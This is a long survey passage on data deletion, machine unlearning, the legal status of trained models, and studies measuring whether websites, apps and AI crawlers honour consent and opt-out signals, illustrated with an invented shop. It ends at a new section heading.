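The shop has Ana's clicks in the original table, analysts' copies, the feature tables and last night's backup. Some records, such as her gift order, also concern other people. A court may order a company to preserve data that it would otherwise have to delete.

*DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework Facebook built to manage deletion in a social network with tens of thousands of data types. The data is spread over several kinds of database, and deleting data from one does not delete related data from the others. Developers define each type of object, such as a user or a photo, and the links between types. For every link, they must declare what happens when the object at its start is deleted.

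| Declaration | Effect of deleting the first object | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Deletes the link and the second object | From a user to the photos they uploaded |
| Shallow | Deletes only the link | From a photo to the user who uploaded it |
| Reference count | Deletes the second object once no other object links to it | From a post to a video that several posts share |

DELF then carries out the deletion across all the databases and retries until it finishes. It also rejects a new data type if no chain of declarations would lead to its deletion. Developers can mark a type as exempt, but only by citing a documented privacy or legal decision.

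Developers forget about deletion when they aren't required to consider it. For a few months in 2019, Instagram's developers could still create certain links without a declaration. Of the 70 they created, 56 had no code to handle deletion. Where declarations were compulsory, a privacy engineer reviewed 334 and found eight wrong. That error rate is low, but Facebook changed its data types so often that it still meant about two wrong declarations a day.

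DELF looks for these mistakes in the data itself. If a link is always created at the same time as the object it points to, the two should probably be deleted together. If thousands of users link to the same photo, as they do when they "like" it, deleting one user should not delete the photo. Judged against the developers' own declarations, such rules of thumb found the right declaration for about three quarters of 4,000 types of link, and 95% of the answers they gave were correct. But they recognised only 61% of the links that matter most for erasure, those that should delete the second object, so they would probably miss around four in ten of the mistakes that leave data behind.

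Over a year, DELF found 3,266 cases in which developers had failed to handle the deletion of a link. Many arose when a team reused an old data type for a new product. For example, Facebook's code for deleting accounts removed a user's mailbox, but when the company built its dating service on the same kind of mailbox, nobody extended the code. DELF reported the gap during internal testing; otherwise, Facebook would have kept the private messages of people who had deleted their dating accounts. In another case, when administrators of Facebook pages deleted their accounts, Facebook did keep the list of pages they had last viewed.

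Companies can also delete too much. In 2018 Facebook discovered a bug that had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. More than ten teams spent 70 days restoring them, but some were lost permanently because their backups had expired before anyone noticed the bug. In 2019 an error in a declaration let Instagram users who shared someone else's photo delete the original. About 17,000 photos were deleted, and the company later restored them.

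DELF, Facebook's deletion system, copies everything it deletes to a restoration log so that accidental deletions can be undone. Because the log holds data that was meant to be deleted, Facebook encrypts it and destroys the key after 90 days. Facebook also keeps ordinary backups for 90 days to recover from accidental deletions and technical failures. Most deletions take less than a minute, but company policy allows up to 90 days for a large account, so in the slowest normal case some copy of a person's data could survive for about six months. A company that restores an old backup has to repeat the deletions made since that backup.

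DELF does not cover the data warehouses that Facebook used for analytics and machine learning. These store logs by date and often have no index for finding one person's rows. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues mention three alternatives: keeping all the data for only a short time, anonymising it, or encrypting it on arrival with a key that the company can delete separately. Ana's shop keeps its click history in this kind of warehouse and trains its models on data from it. DELF's results are good evidence about photos and messages, but they provide little evidence about the data most likely to end up in a model.

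### Exact and approximate unlearning

Once a model has been trained on Ana's clicks, deleting those rows from storage does not change the model. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, each of which depends on all the earlier ones, so Ana's contribution is not stored in any particular parameter. The sure way to remove it is to train a new model without her data, which is expensive for a large model. Biega and Finck list the economic cost and environmental impact among the main obstacles to applying the GDPR's principles to machine learning. Research on machine unlearning looks for less expensive ways to remove the influence of deleted data.

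It is not obvious what counts as success, because training is partly random. The program usually shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data give two different models, and there is no single correct model to compare with. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probabilities. Unlearning is exact if training with Ana's data and then removing it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without her from the beginning. For every set *T* of possible models:

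```
P[unlearned model is in T]  =  P[retrained model is in T]
```

Nobody, including a regulator, can confirm exact unlearning by examining the finished model, because the same parameters could arise with or without Ana's data. The evidence has to come from the training procedure and records showing that the company followed it.

Approximate unlearning lets the two probabilities differ by a limited amount, which two small numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), determine:

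```
P[unlearned model is in T]  ≤  e^ε × P[retrained model is in T] + δ
P[retrained model is in T]  ≤  e^ε × P[unlearned model is in T] + δ
```

If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. A nonzero δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails.

One method of this kind, by Guo and colleagues, calculates in a single step how the parameters would shift without the deleted example, then adds random noise to hide the remaining error. Bourtoule and colleagues consider it effective for simple models such as linear regression, but not for deep networks trained from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that real implementations do not always satisfy the mathematical assumptions behind the proofs,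 in which case the method may still work well but the guarantee no longer holds. They leave it to policymakers to decide whether an approximation is good enough, and the GDPR does not specify a value of ε that would count as erasure.

### Retraining one shard at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues' own method makes retraining cheaper by planning for it. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated.

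1. The company divides the training data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard, and these models exchange no information.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, it asks all the models and takes a majority vote, or averages their answers.
5. To delete an example, it goes back to the last copy saved before the example's slice, and retrains that one model from there.

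*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classifies this as an exact method. Sharding works for any kind of model, but slicing works only for models that learn incrementally.

The saving depends on how many shards a batch of deletions touches. With 20 shards, the chance that one random deletion misses a particular shard is 19 in 20, or 0.95. The chance that 20 deletions all miss it is 0.95^20, about 0.36, so the chance that at least one hits it is 0.64. Over all the shards, the expected number to retrain is

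```
20 × (1 − 0.95^20)  ≈  12.8
```

The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Deletions in the batch | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 8 | 6.7 | 34% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

If the shop handled the 20 requests one by one, it would retrain a shard 20 times, as much work as training the whole model once. Handling them in a batch saves a third of that work, but people have to wait. By 60 requests, sharding has almost no advantage left, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that it helps only while there are fewer than about three times as many requests as shards. Slicing helps a little more, because retraining can start from a copy saved partway through training. For a single request, it makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average, and the shop has to store all the saved copies.

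Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting about 0.003% of the data. SISA was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.5 times as fast for 18 deletions from a collection of house-number photographs. In both cases the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. SISA did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the right answer was among the model's top five predictions 19 percentage points less often, because each shard had too few pictures of each category.

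Starting from a model already trained on public data closes most of this gap. In a test with ten shards, it reduced the accuracy loss to about four points for the model's top guess and less than one point for its top five. However, retraining a shard protects only people in the shop's own data. If the public data included Ana, retraining would not change the starting model.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that few people ask for deletion, and cite work suggesting that requests affect about one in a million data points. That estimate draws on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, and it is probably too low for the shop. Asking a search engine to remove a link takes some effort, while withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a shop with a switch in its app might well get 60 withdrawals in an afternoon. A larger dataset would hardly reduce the share of shards to retrain,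 since that depends only on the number of requests and the number of shards.

The shop would also have to divide its data by customer. If it scattered 200 of Ana's clicks at random over 20 shards, her deletion request alone would almost certainly affect every shard. The shop could also put the customers most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that this reduced retraining, but they warn that it may make predictions less fair if those customers have something in common.

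According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exact deletion also requires that people's requests not depend on what the model has shown them. If Ben asks for deletion because a recommendation revealed something about him, his request depends partly on how the data was randomly divided into shards. Drawing each shard independently restores a guarantee, but one person's data can then be in several shards, so deleting it takes more computation.

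Researchers are still adapting the method to image classifiers. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) tests variants that remove a whole category of images. This differs from honouring one person's request because, when the data is divided randomly, every shard is likely to contain examples of the category.

For a model as small as the shop's, regular retraining is a simpler way to unlearn exactly. Many companies already retrain such models to keep up with new products. If each training run starts from scratch and leaves out everyone who has withdrawn, the next model will be free of their data without any extra training runs. The shop then only has to decide how long it may use the old model.

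### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy limits what any one person can contribute during training. The usual method for neural networks caps the effect of each example on each update and adds random noise. The guarantee has the same form as the bound for approximate unlearning, but it compares training with and without a person's data and involves no deletion step.

If the shop trains with ε at 0.1, the finished model therefore already satisfies the approximate bound for Ben, and the shop could leave the model unchanged when he withdraws. Some researchers argue that this makes unlearning unnecessary. Bourtoule and colleagues disagree, because they hold that a person who has left must have no influence on the model at all. Differential privacy always leaves a little influence unless ε is zero, and at zero the model could not learn anything from anyone.

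The guarantee also weakens as more people leave. For 20 people together, ε rises from 0.1 to 2, and an outcome can be more than seven times as likely with their data as without it. The shop has to choose ε before training, without knowing how many customers will withdraw, and a smaller ε makes the model less accurate for everyone. It also has to apply the cap to each customer, since a cap on each click gives much less protection to someone with hundreds of clicks.

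So differential privacy is a strong argument in Ben's case, where the training was lawful and the question is what remains in the model. It does not help the shop with Ana, because the training job read her clicks even though she had refused, and adding noise afterwards does not give that use a legal basis.

### Unlearning in language models

For models that generate text or images, researchers use the word "unlearning" more loosely. Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of certain training data from the model's parameters, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They argue that policymakers want both and tend to assume that achieving one also achieves the other.

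Removing data from large models trained on web data is hard. Developers have to set up shards before training, so they cannot apply the method to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. They also have to find the data. A shop can look up Ana's customer number, but text and pictures collected from the web are not arranged by person. If someone asks a developer to remove pictures of them, it is unclear whether that includes family photographs or pictures where they are passing in the background.

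Even perfect removal of data from a model does not prevent unwanted outputs. A model that was never trained on a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user enters a person's age and address, the model might correctly guess their health from what it learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's own holiday photographs of the character.

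Most proposed methods for removing knowledge from language models only suppress it. They train the model a little further, or edit some of its parameters, until it stops giving certain answers. Researchers measure success by questioning the model before and after. Safety researchers often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security risks, and treat a lower score as a sign that the knowledge is gone.

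This kind of test cannot show whether a model has lost the information or only stopped revealing it, and there is evidence for the latter. Bogen and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on harmless, unrelated material restored such a model's ability to answer the suppressed questions. Users can also supply the missing facts in their prompt, and the model then reasons with them as if it had never unlearned anything. Suppression can also change the answers to questions that seem unrelated to the target.

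Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods will probably never deliver full legal compliance, and that judges and regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts. The evidence supports them on suppression, because a company that promises to erase data but only trains its model not to reveal it has not erased it.

The argument has less force against removal, at least for data protection. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition requires only that the model could have arisen without the person's data, whatever it outputs. Where the complaint is that somebody used the data without consent, such a model is most of what the person can ask for. Bogen and colleagues accept that deletion may be enough in that case, even if the model can still be used to infer things about the person from other people's data. Their examples also don't apply well to a model like the shop's,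 which can only rank existing products.

### Filters on the output

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers before the user sees them. This output filter takes few resources, and the developer can add a name to it on the day a request arrives. Bogen and colleagues compare this approach with a 2019 judgment of the EU Court of Justice on search engines. Google had to remove certain links from the search results for a person's name in EU member states, but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its own storage.

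The comparison suits people who mainly want strangers to stop finding something about them, but it suits Ana less well because she objects to the shop's own use of her data. Filtering also requires a way to recognise what to block, so the developer may have to keep information about the person who requested deletion. A filter that blocks a name also blocks answers about everyone else with that name. Filtering offers no protection once the developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

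The Council's proposed rule on leftover sensitive data in AI training would nonetheless accept this kind of shielding where deletion is technically impossible.

### When a model contains personal data

Whether the shop may keep using its model after Ben's withdrawal depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a trained model is not always anonymous, even though it contains only numbers. Information from the training data may remain in the parameters, and someone may be able to extract it.

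A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model may pass if only employees can access it but fail if the company publishes it. Some models fail because of what they are designed to do, such as imitate a particular person's voice.

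The company has to provide the evidence. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at how it selected its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model held up against known attacks. Passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to the attacks tested. Output filters may make it harder to obtain data by querying the model, but the EDPB says they may do nothing against direct extraction. This fits Bogen and colleagues' distinction between a model and its output. The EDPB mentions both filters and unlearning as measures that can reduce the harm to people when a company relies on legitimate interests, which gives them some legal value without treating them as erasure.

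The EDPB also considers what follows if the training was unlawful, as it would be in Ana's case.

- *The model still contains personal data, and the company that trained it uses it.* The authority has to judge whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If that use relies on legitimate interests, the earlier violation counts in the balancing.
- *The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it.* The second company should have checked where the model came from. It will find it hard to plead ignorance if an authority or a court had already ruled against the developer.
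- *The model is anonymous by the time anyone uses it.* The GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

Authorities can still act against unlawful training, so the last rule does not guarantee that a company can keep a model trained on data it had no right to use. They may impose a fine or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. They may consider whether the company could remedy the violation another way, such as by retraining. A shop that can retrain in one night is therefore in a better position than a developer whose model took months to train, although an authority may also consider the developer's cost when deciding what is proportionate.

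Companies can calculate little from this, because the EDPB gives no threshold for "insignificant" and national authorities decide case by case. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interests can support training but wrote that organisations had hoped for more practical solutions.

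### Orders to delete whole models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has got companies to delete models without first settling whether the models contain personal data. In its best-known case, the commission alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had used customers' photos to develop face recognition and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission.

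Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because it takes from the company what it gained by breaking the law. It avoids the technical uncertainties of unlearning, since nobody has to show what a model remembers, but it also destroys what the model learned from the data of people who had agreed to its use. Bogen and colleagues think that deleting a whole model because one person asks for erasure would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17. The two American cases instead involved companies that had allegedly misused the data of a large group of customers. Both were settled, so they do not show how a court would have ruled if the companies had fought the demand.

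Deleting a model file takes seconds, but the company also has to find the model's copies, its later versions and any other models built from it. To find them, the company needs data lineage that extends past the training job, like the labels that Meta's models inherit from their training data.

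## Measuring whether websites and apps obey consent

Outsiders can check much more of what a website does with consent than of what a company does in its data warehouse or training jobs, which they can rarely inspect. The visitor's browser stores the consent choice and sends the requests, so a researcher can record both. Birrell and colleagues reviewed 270 papers on internet privacy laws, of which 160 were measurement studies. Of all 270 papers, 87% dealt with the GDPR, and only six considered any law outside Europe and the United States.

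Suppose the invented shop puts advertisements on its website, and Ana clicks "reject" on its cookie banner. *Why Consent Fails in Practice* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) describes the chain of programs that has to pass on her choice.

1. *Banner.* It shows the options and registers her click.
2. *Consent management platform.* This is a service, usually from an outside company, that supplies the banner. It turns the click into a consent signal and stores it in her browser.
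3. *Scripts on the page.* They make the signal available to other companies through a cookie, a function those companies can call, or a parameter in a web address.
4. *Advertising and analytics systems.* They are supposed to read the signal and obey it.

Better software at the shop cannot fix one weakness in the chain. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), sites contact advertising companies as usual, attach a flag marking the person as opted out, and rely on the recipients to discard the data. By the time an advertiser reads Ana's refusal, it already has her IP address and usually knows which site she is on.

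### Signals that nobody had to obey

The first attempt to automate such choices was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in the 1990s. A website published its data practices in a machine-readable form, and the browser compared them with the user's preferences. The SPECIAL project later did something similar when it checked a company's plans against a consent. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) write in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that P3P failed because websites didn't have to take part and few did. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also blame its complexity in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*.

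Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, was a simple signal. The browser added one line to each request to indicate that the user did not want to be tracked. The major browsers adopted it, but websites could ignore it, and Californian law required them only to state whether they complied.

### The advertising industry's framework

In April 2018, a month before the GDPR applied, the trade association IAB Europe published the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF). Consent platforms and advertising companies register with the association and agree on a common format, the consent string. Decoded and simplified, a string from the framework's first version might look like this:

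```
created:            2019-03-05 18:02
platform:           139
allowed purposes:   1, 5
allowed companies:  12, 76, 301
```

Each number refers to an entry in a public list. The first version had five purposes, and by October 2019 it had 550 registered advertising companies. Before company 76 uses Ana's data for purpose 5, it should check that both numbers are in the string. The string records what the platform reported, which doesn't prove that Ana clicked anything.

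In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority decided that the framework violated the GDPR, and IAB Europe appealed. The EU Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that a consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also ruled that IAB Europe can be a joint controller of the strings because it sets the rules for them, but is not automatically responsible for what advertisers do afterwards. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, but agreed that IAB Europe shares responsibility for the strings. Even the record of Ana's refusal therefore needs a legal basis, and an organisation that only designs a signal may be legally responsible for it.

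### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to every request, and scripts can read the setting too. Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox have it built in. Unlike Do Not Track, GPC has legal backing under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which requires businesses to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share the person's data. Kochar and colleagues report that the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have acted against companies that ignored it.

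Counts of the states with such rules differ. *Technical Report* (2025) lists four that required businesses to respect GPC in November 2025: California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey. *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counts ten by the end of that year, but includes laws that accept GPC "or a similar universal opt-out mechanism". From 2027, California will also require every browser to offer the setting. The EU's Council has removed such a requirement from the Digital Omnibus.

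People seem to want Global Privacy Control (GPC). In the survey for *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94% of participants said they would turn it on, and 81% correctly understood what it does. Since January 2026, California has required websites to confirm that they have honoured the GPC signal. Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many consent banners word this confirmation so confusingly that it is hard to tell whether the confusion is deliberate or due to incompetence.

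GPC covers less than its name suggests. It does not stop the shop from training its own ranking model on Ana's clicks.

### Refusing cookies on European websites

The usual experiment uses a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, to compare how each site behaves before any consent choice, after accepting and after refusing. For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026), the crawler also cleared the browser's cache and reloaded the page after accepting, so that every script waiting for consent would run. Many studies test only what happens before the choice because, as *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) explains, a program can easily check this on a large number of sites.

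Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, examined the consent signal. In September 2019 they crawled 22,949 websites from France and found 1,426 with TCF banners. Using a program that imitated an advertiser, they requested the consent string from each consent platform. On 141 of these sites (about 10%), the string already contained consent to at least one purpose before anyone had interacted with the banner.

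The team then tested 560 of these sites by hand and found no way to refuse consent on 38. Of the 508 sites where they could refuse, 236 had some options already ticked, and 27 stored consent to all five purposes after a refusal. Another 34 stored consent to between one and four purposes, but Matte and colleagues did not count these because a company might claim legitimate interests for some purposes. Some platforms also wrote the string to a cookie that other websites could read. On 20 sites, this shared cookie contained consent after the tester had refused, so other sites could unknowingly rely on false consent.

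IAB Europe has since replaced the version that Matte and colleagues tested, and later researchers examined more than the consent string. In *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection*, Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues (2022) checked whether websites described their cookies correctly. In a talk of the same title, Kubicek reported at least one potential violation on 94.7% of almost 30,000 sites. That figure includes sites that put a cookie in the wrong category or misstated when it expires, so it does not mean that nearly all sites ignored a refusal. The team also built CookieBlock, a browser extension that removes unwanted cookies without relying on the site. On 100 randomly chosen sites, it filtered out about 90% of privacy-invasive cookies, and the sites mostly kept working.

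Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, argue that earlier automated studies were skewed because they covered only sites that used particular consent platforms. Their crawler uses machine learning to recognise buttons by their text, so it works regardless of which platform a site uses. It visited about 97,000 sites popular in the EU and the UK and tried up to five things on each: accepting, rejecting, closing the banner, saving the default settings and doing nothing. Of the banners it found, 56.7% offered no way to refuse. Of the sites that did offer one, 65.4% probably kept collecting data after a refusal, judging by the advertising and analytics cookies they set. The most popular sites were more likely to have a reject button, but also more likely to ignore a refusal.

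Matte and colleagues found that 5% of sites ignored a refusal, while Bouhoula and colleagues found 65%. The studies differ in their samples and dates, and also in what they measured. Matte and colleagues read the stored consent string and counted only the worst cases, while Bouhoula and colleagues looked at the cookies that arrived. A site can store a visitor's refusal correctly and still load an advertiser's cookie. The much higher second figure suggests that sites fail to obey a refusal more often than they fail to record it.

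A banner can also fail before anyone clicks, if it states its purposes too vaguely for the site to obey the user's choice. In *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, Santos and Rossi (2021) read about 400 banners and found that 61% named vague purposes such as "user experience enhancement". Almost any use of Ana's clicks would fit that description. Bouhoula and colleagues later found that 26.1% of websites did not declare adequate purposes. Their crawler also read the settings pages behind the banner, which may explain part of the difference.

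Cookie banners have slowly improved. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. A manual check of 500 sites showed that their method had caught only about half of the banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. They also did not test whether rejecting worked.

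Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners, often under pressure, drove the improvement. The share of sites using a consent platform rose from 12% to 40% over the same period, but no major platform ever moved all its customers to a compliant design. Although 55% of banners from the platform Cookiebot had a reject option in 2024, compared with 27% of banners that sites had built or obtained elsewhere, the rates rose in much the same way with and without a platform. After noyb complained about 500 sites that used the platform OneTrust, 42% of them fixed their problems within about three months.

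The newest figures come from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), published in November. Sites with a banner made an average of 43.4 requests to trackers before any choice, 218.5 after the crawler accepted and 44.5 after it refused. Refusing therefore avoids a fivefold increase. Yet of the 602 sites where the crawler could refuse, 62% made more tracker requests afterwards than before. That percentage overstates how much tracking continues because sites ignore refusals, since it includes sites that made only one extra request. The 43 requests before any choice deserve more attention, because in the EU a site needs consent before it sets advertising cookies.

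All these experiments test refusal at the first visit. Ana's withdrawal in May is harder, because other companies may already have copied her consent. Santos, Bielova and Matte (2020), in *Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?*, argue that when a user withdraws consent, the site should delete the cookie that stores it and inform every third party that received it. To test withdrawal, Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues (2025) check whether tracking cookies disappear, whether the browser stores the new choice, and whether the other companies are informed.

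### Where Californian opt-outs get lost

The American branch of the IAB built a similar framework for the CCPA. Its signal, the US Privacy String, has four characters. In `1YYN`, the second Y means the person has opted out of the sale of their data. Aziz and Wilson (2024), in *Johnny Still Can't Opt-out*, followed this string from 10,000 popular websites to their advertisers. Between April 2023 and February 2024 they crawled the sites four times from Californian addresses: twice without opting out, once with GPC turned on, and once with a program that supplied an opted-out string on every page.

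| Step | What should happen | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Website offers the string | Sites that load advertising or analytics code make it available | 821 sites did; about 6,800 loaded such code |
| Website translates GPC | The string changes to "opted out" | 380 of 825 sites changed it |
| Advertising script reads the string | Every company checks before acting | 257 of 2,631 companies' web domains ever did, and about half of those did so every time |
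| Companies inform each other | The string goes along with each request | 17.9% of request chains carried it at least once, on sites that offered it |

These losses multiply because web advertising works through chains in which one company's script calls another's. The typical chain had five links, and when the string appeared in a chain, it was usually in only one request. Some companies also sent it under a non-standard name, such as `ccpa` instead of `us_privacy`, so a recipient that looked for the standard name would miss it.

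Aziz and Wilson counted tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit, on 793 sites and found that neither GPC nor the opted-out string reduced their number by a meaningful amount. They concede that a company may have received the data and then discarded it, but expect such hidden compliance to be rare because the string reached so few recipients. This reasoning works for the string but is much weaker for GPC, because the browser sent GPC directly to every company it contacted and the experiment cannot show what those companies did next.

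Aziz and Wilson conclude that the browser should send the signal, because it can attach it to every request, and that advertisers should have to act on GPC when they receive it directly. In their 2026 account, they name the same weak points: too few companies adopt the standards, some configure them wrongly, and what companies deploy differs from the standards. A better string format would fix none of these problems. IAB has since replaced the US Privacy String with a broader format, the Global Privacy Platform, but it too depends on scripts that other scripts can bypass.

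Hausladen and colleagues tested GPC three times on 11,708 sites. Their crawler sent the signal and checked whether four kinds of record, including the US Privacy String, changed to "opted out". The share of sites where all the records changed correctly was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April. A smaller study had found 12% in August 2022, though it selected its sites differently.

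The 45% covers only sites that had at least one of the four records. About two thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had none, so the crawl could not show how they treated the signal. About 15% of all the sites that appeared to sell or share data demonstrably passed the opt-out on.

*Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) used the same crawler on the websites of roughly 2,000 American banks and reports that 64 respected GPC, while 60% set marketing cookies from other companies. The CCPA exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which weakens these results as evidence of lawbreaking.

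A more recent audit by the company webXray found that most popular websites still tracked users who had opted out, including sites with Google-certified banners. *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for violations to sue over. The company therefore has an interest in finding many violations, although its result agrees with the academic studies. Kochar and colleagues, whose group includes some of GPC's developers, describe compliance as improving "steadily, albeit slowly".

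### Apps and AI agents

To test an app, researchers install it on a phone and route the phone's traffic through a computer that decrypts and records it. They search the recording for known values, such as the phone's advertising identifier or location, and note which companies receive them. They then compare the results with what the developer declared in the privacy policy or the app store's label, using a language-processing program to extract the policy's statements about data. An app labeled "no data collected" contradicts its label if it sends the advertising identifier to an advertising network.

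Such comparisons have found contradictions of this kind in both major app stores, where developers fill in the labels themselves. Agreement between disclosures and observed traffic is harder to interpret, because the tester may not have opened the screen that sends the data, or the app may have scrambled the values before sending them. A policy that says the developer "may share information with partners" is also compatible with almost any traffic.

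*Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024) tested whether Android apps respond to an opt-out. The researchers turned on GPC or deleted the phone's advertising identifier, then read the privacy flags that apps sent to advertising networks. Neither step changed the flags much. A few apps sent "opted out", but generally regardless of the user's choice, because the developer had set it for everyone or because the request came from a Californian IP address. The flag alone therefore doesn't show that an app respected the user's choice.

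AI agents that book trips or make purchases make it harder to pass on a user's privacy preferences. A browser contacts each website itself and can attach GPC every time. An agent may hand a booking to a second agent, which calls a hotel's agent, so the user's name and travel dates reach all three, though the user usually knows only about the first. Kochar and colleagues audited the documented privacy settings of 30 AI products and built eight prototypes that send preferences through the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and each other. The prototypes show that these protocols can carry a privacy signal. Do Not Track signals also reached websites without difficulty, so the harder question is who would have to obey the signal.

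### Website owners' preferences about AI training

Websites also send signals to companies that collect text and pictures for training AI models. The oldest is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. These two lines ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, to stay away from the whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A robots.txt file doesn't block anything, and a crawler can ignore it or give a false name. It also names crawlers instead of uses. A site owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data can say so only if the company collecting the pages gives its search and training crawlers different names. Database permissions have the same limitation. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences to address it for websites.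 Its drafts let a site add a line such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, either in robots.txt or in the HTTP headers sent with each page.

To test whether crawlers obey robots.txt, researchers publish a site that uses the file to forbid a certain crawler. They then check the server's log to see whether the crawler fetched robots.txt and whether it went on to request forbidden pages. Crawlers that large AI companies use to collect training data have mostly stayed out when told to, while some other bots read the file and ignored it, or never fetched it. Even when the log contains no forbidden requests, the company running the crawler may have obtained the same pages from someone who had already copied them.

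Privacy researchers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to their crawlers. Matte and colleagues obeyed it and skipped 3,633 of the 28,257 sites on their list. Bouhoula and colleagues ignored it because they believe it is meant for search engines, not research. An AI company could make a similar argument about its own crawler, which is one reason to have a signal that specifies which uses it covers.

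None of these files records a data subject's consent. Suppose Ana posts a product review under her own name on a forum. The forum's owner chooses whether to permit AI training. If the owner permits it, a developer who trains on the review still needs a legal basis for using Ana's personal data. If the owner forbids it, Ana gains some protection by accident, but the ban would apply even if she were happy to take part. EU copyright law lets rightsholders use machine-readable notices to reserve their works against automated mining, but that right covers works, and Ana has data protection rights whether or not she owns the text that mentions her.

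### What never passes through the browser

A crawler recognises trackers by their web addresses. If the shop's page sends Ana's clicks only to the shop, and the shop's server forwards them to an advertiser, the crawler does not detect the transfer to the advertiser. A website can therefore look better in these studies by moving the same data transfer to its server. The studies can also overstate violations, because a cookie or a request shows that a company could collect data, but not that it kept any, so careful researchers report "potential" or "suspected" violations.

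*Opted Out, Yet Tracked* partly gets round this by examining advertising bids. Advertisers compete to show an advertisement to a particular visitor, and they tend to bid more if they know the visitor's interests. Researchers can build a browsing history in a test browser, opt out, and see whether the bids still reflect that history. If they do, somebody is probably still using the data. Tests of four consent platforms and an industry opt-out page indicated that in many cases companies kept using data after the opt-out. The method detects only uses that affect a bid, and it cannot always identify the company that passed the data on.

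Measuring app traffic could not show whether Ana's clicks were used for the training she refused in March. Her app legitimately sends her clicks for other purposes, and the traffic from her phone looks exactly the same whether or not a job later copies them into a training set.

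## Requests for access and erasure as field experiments

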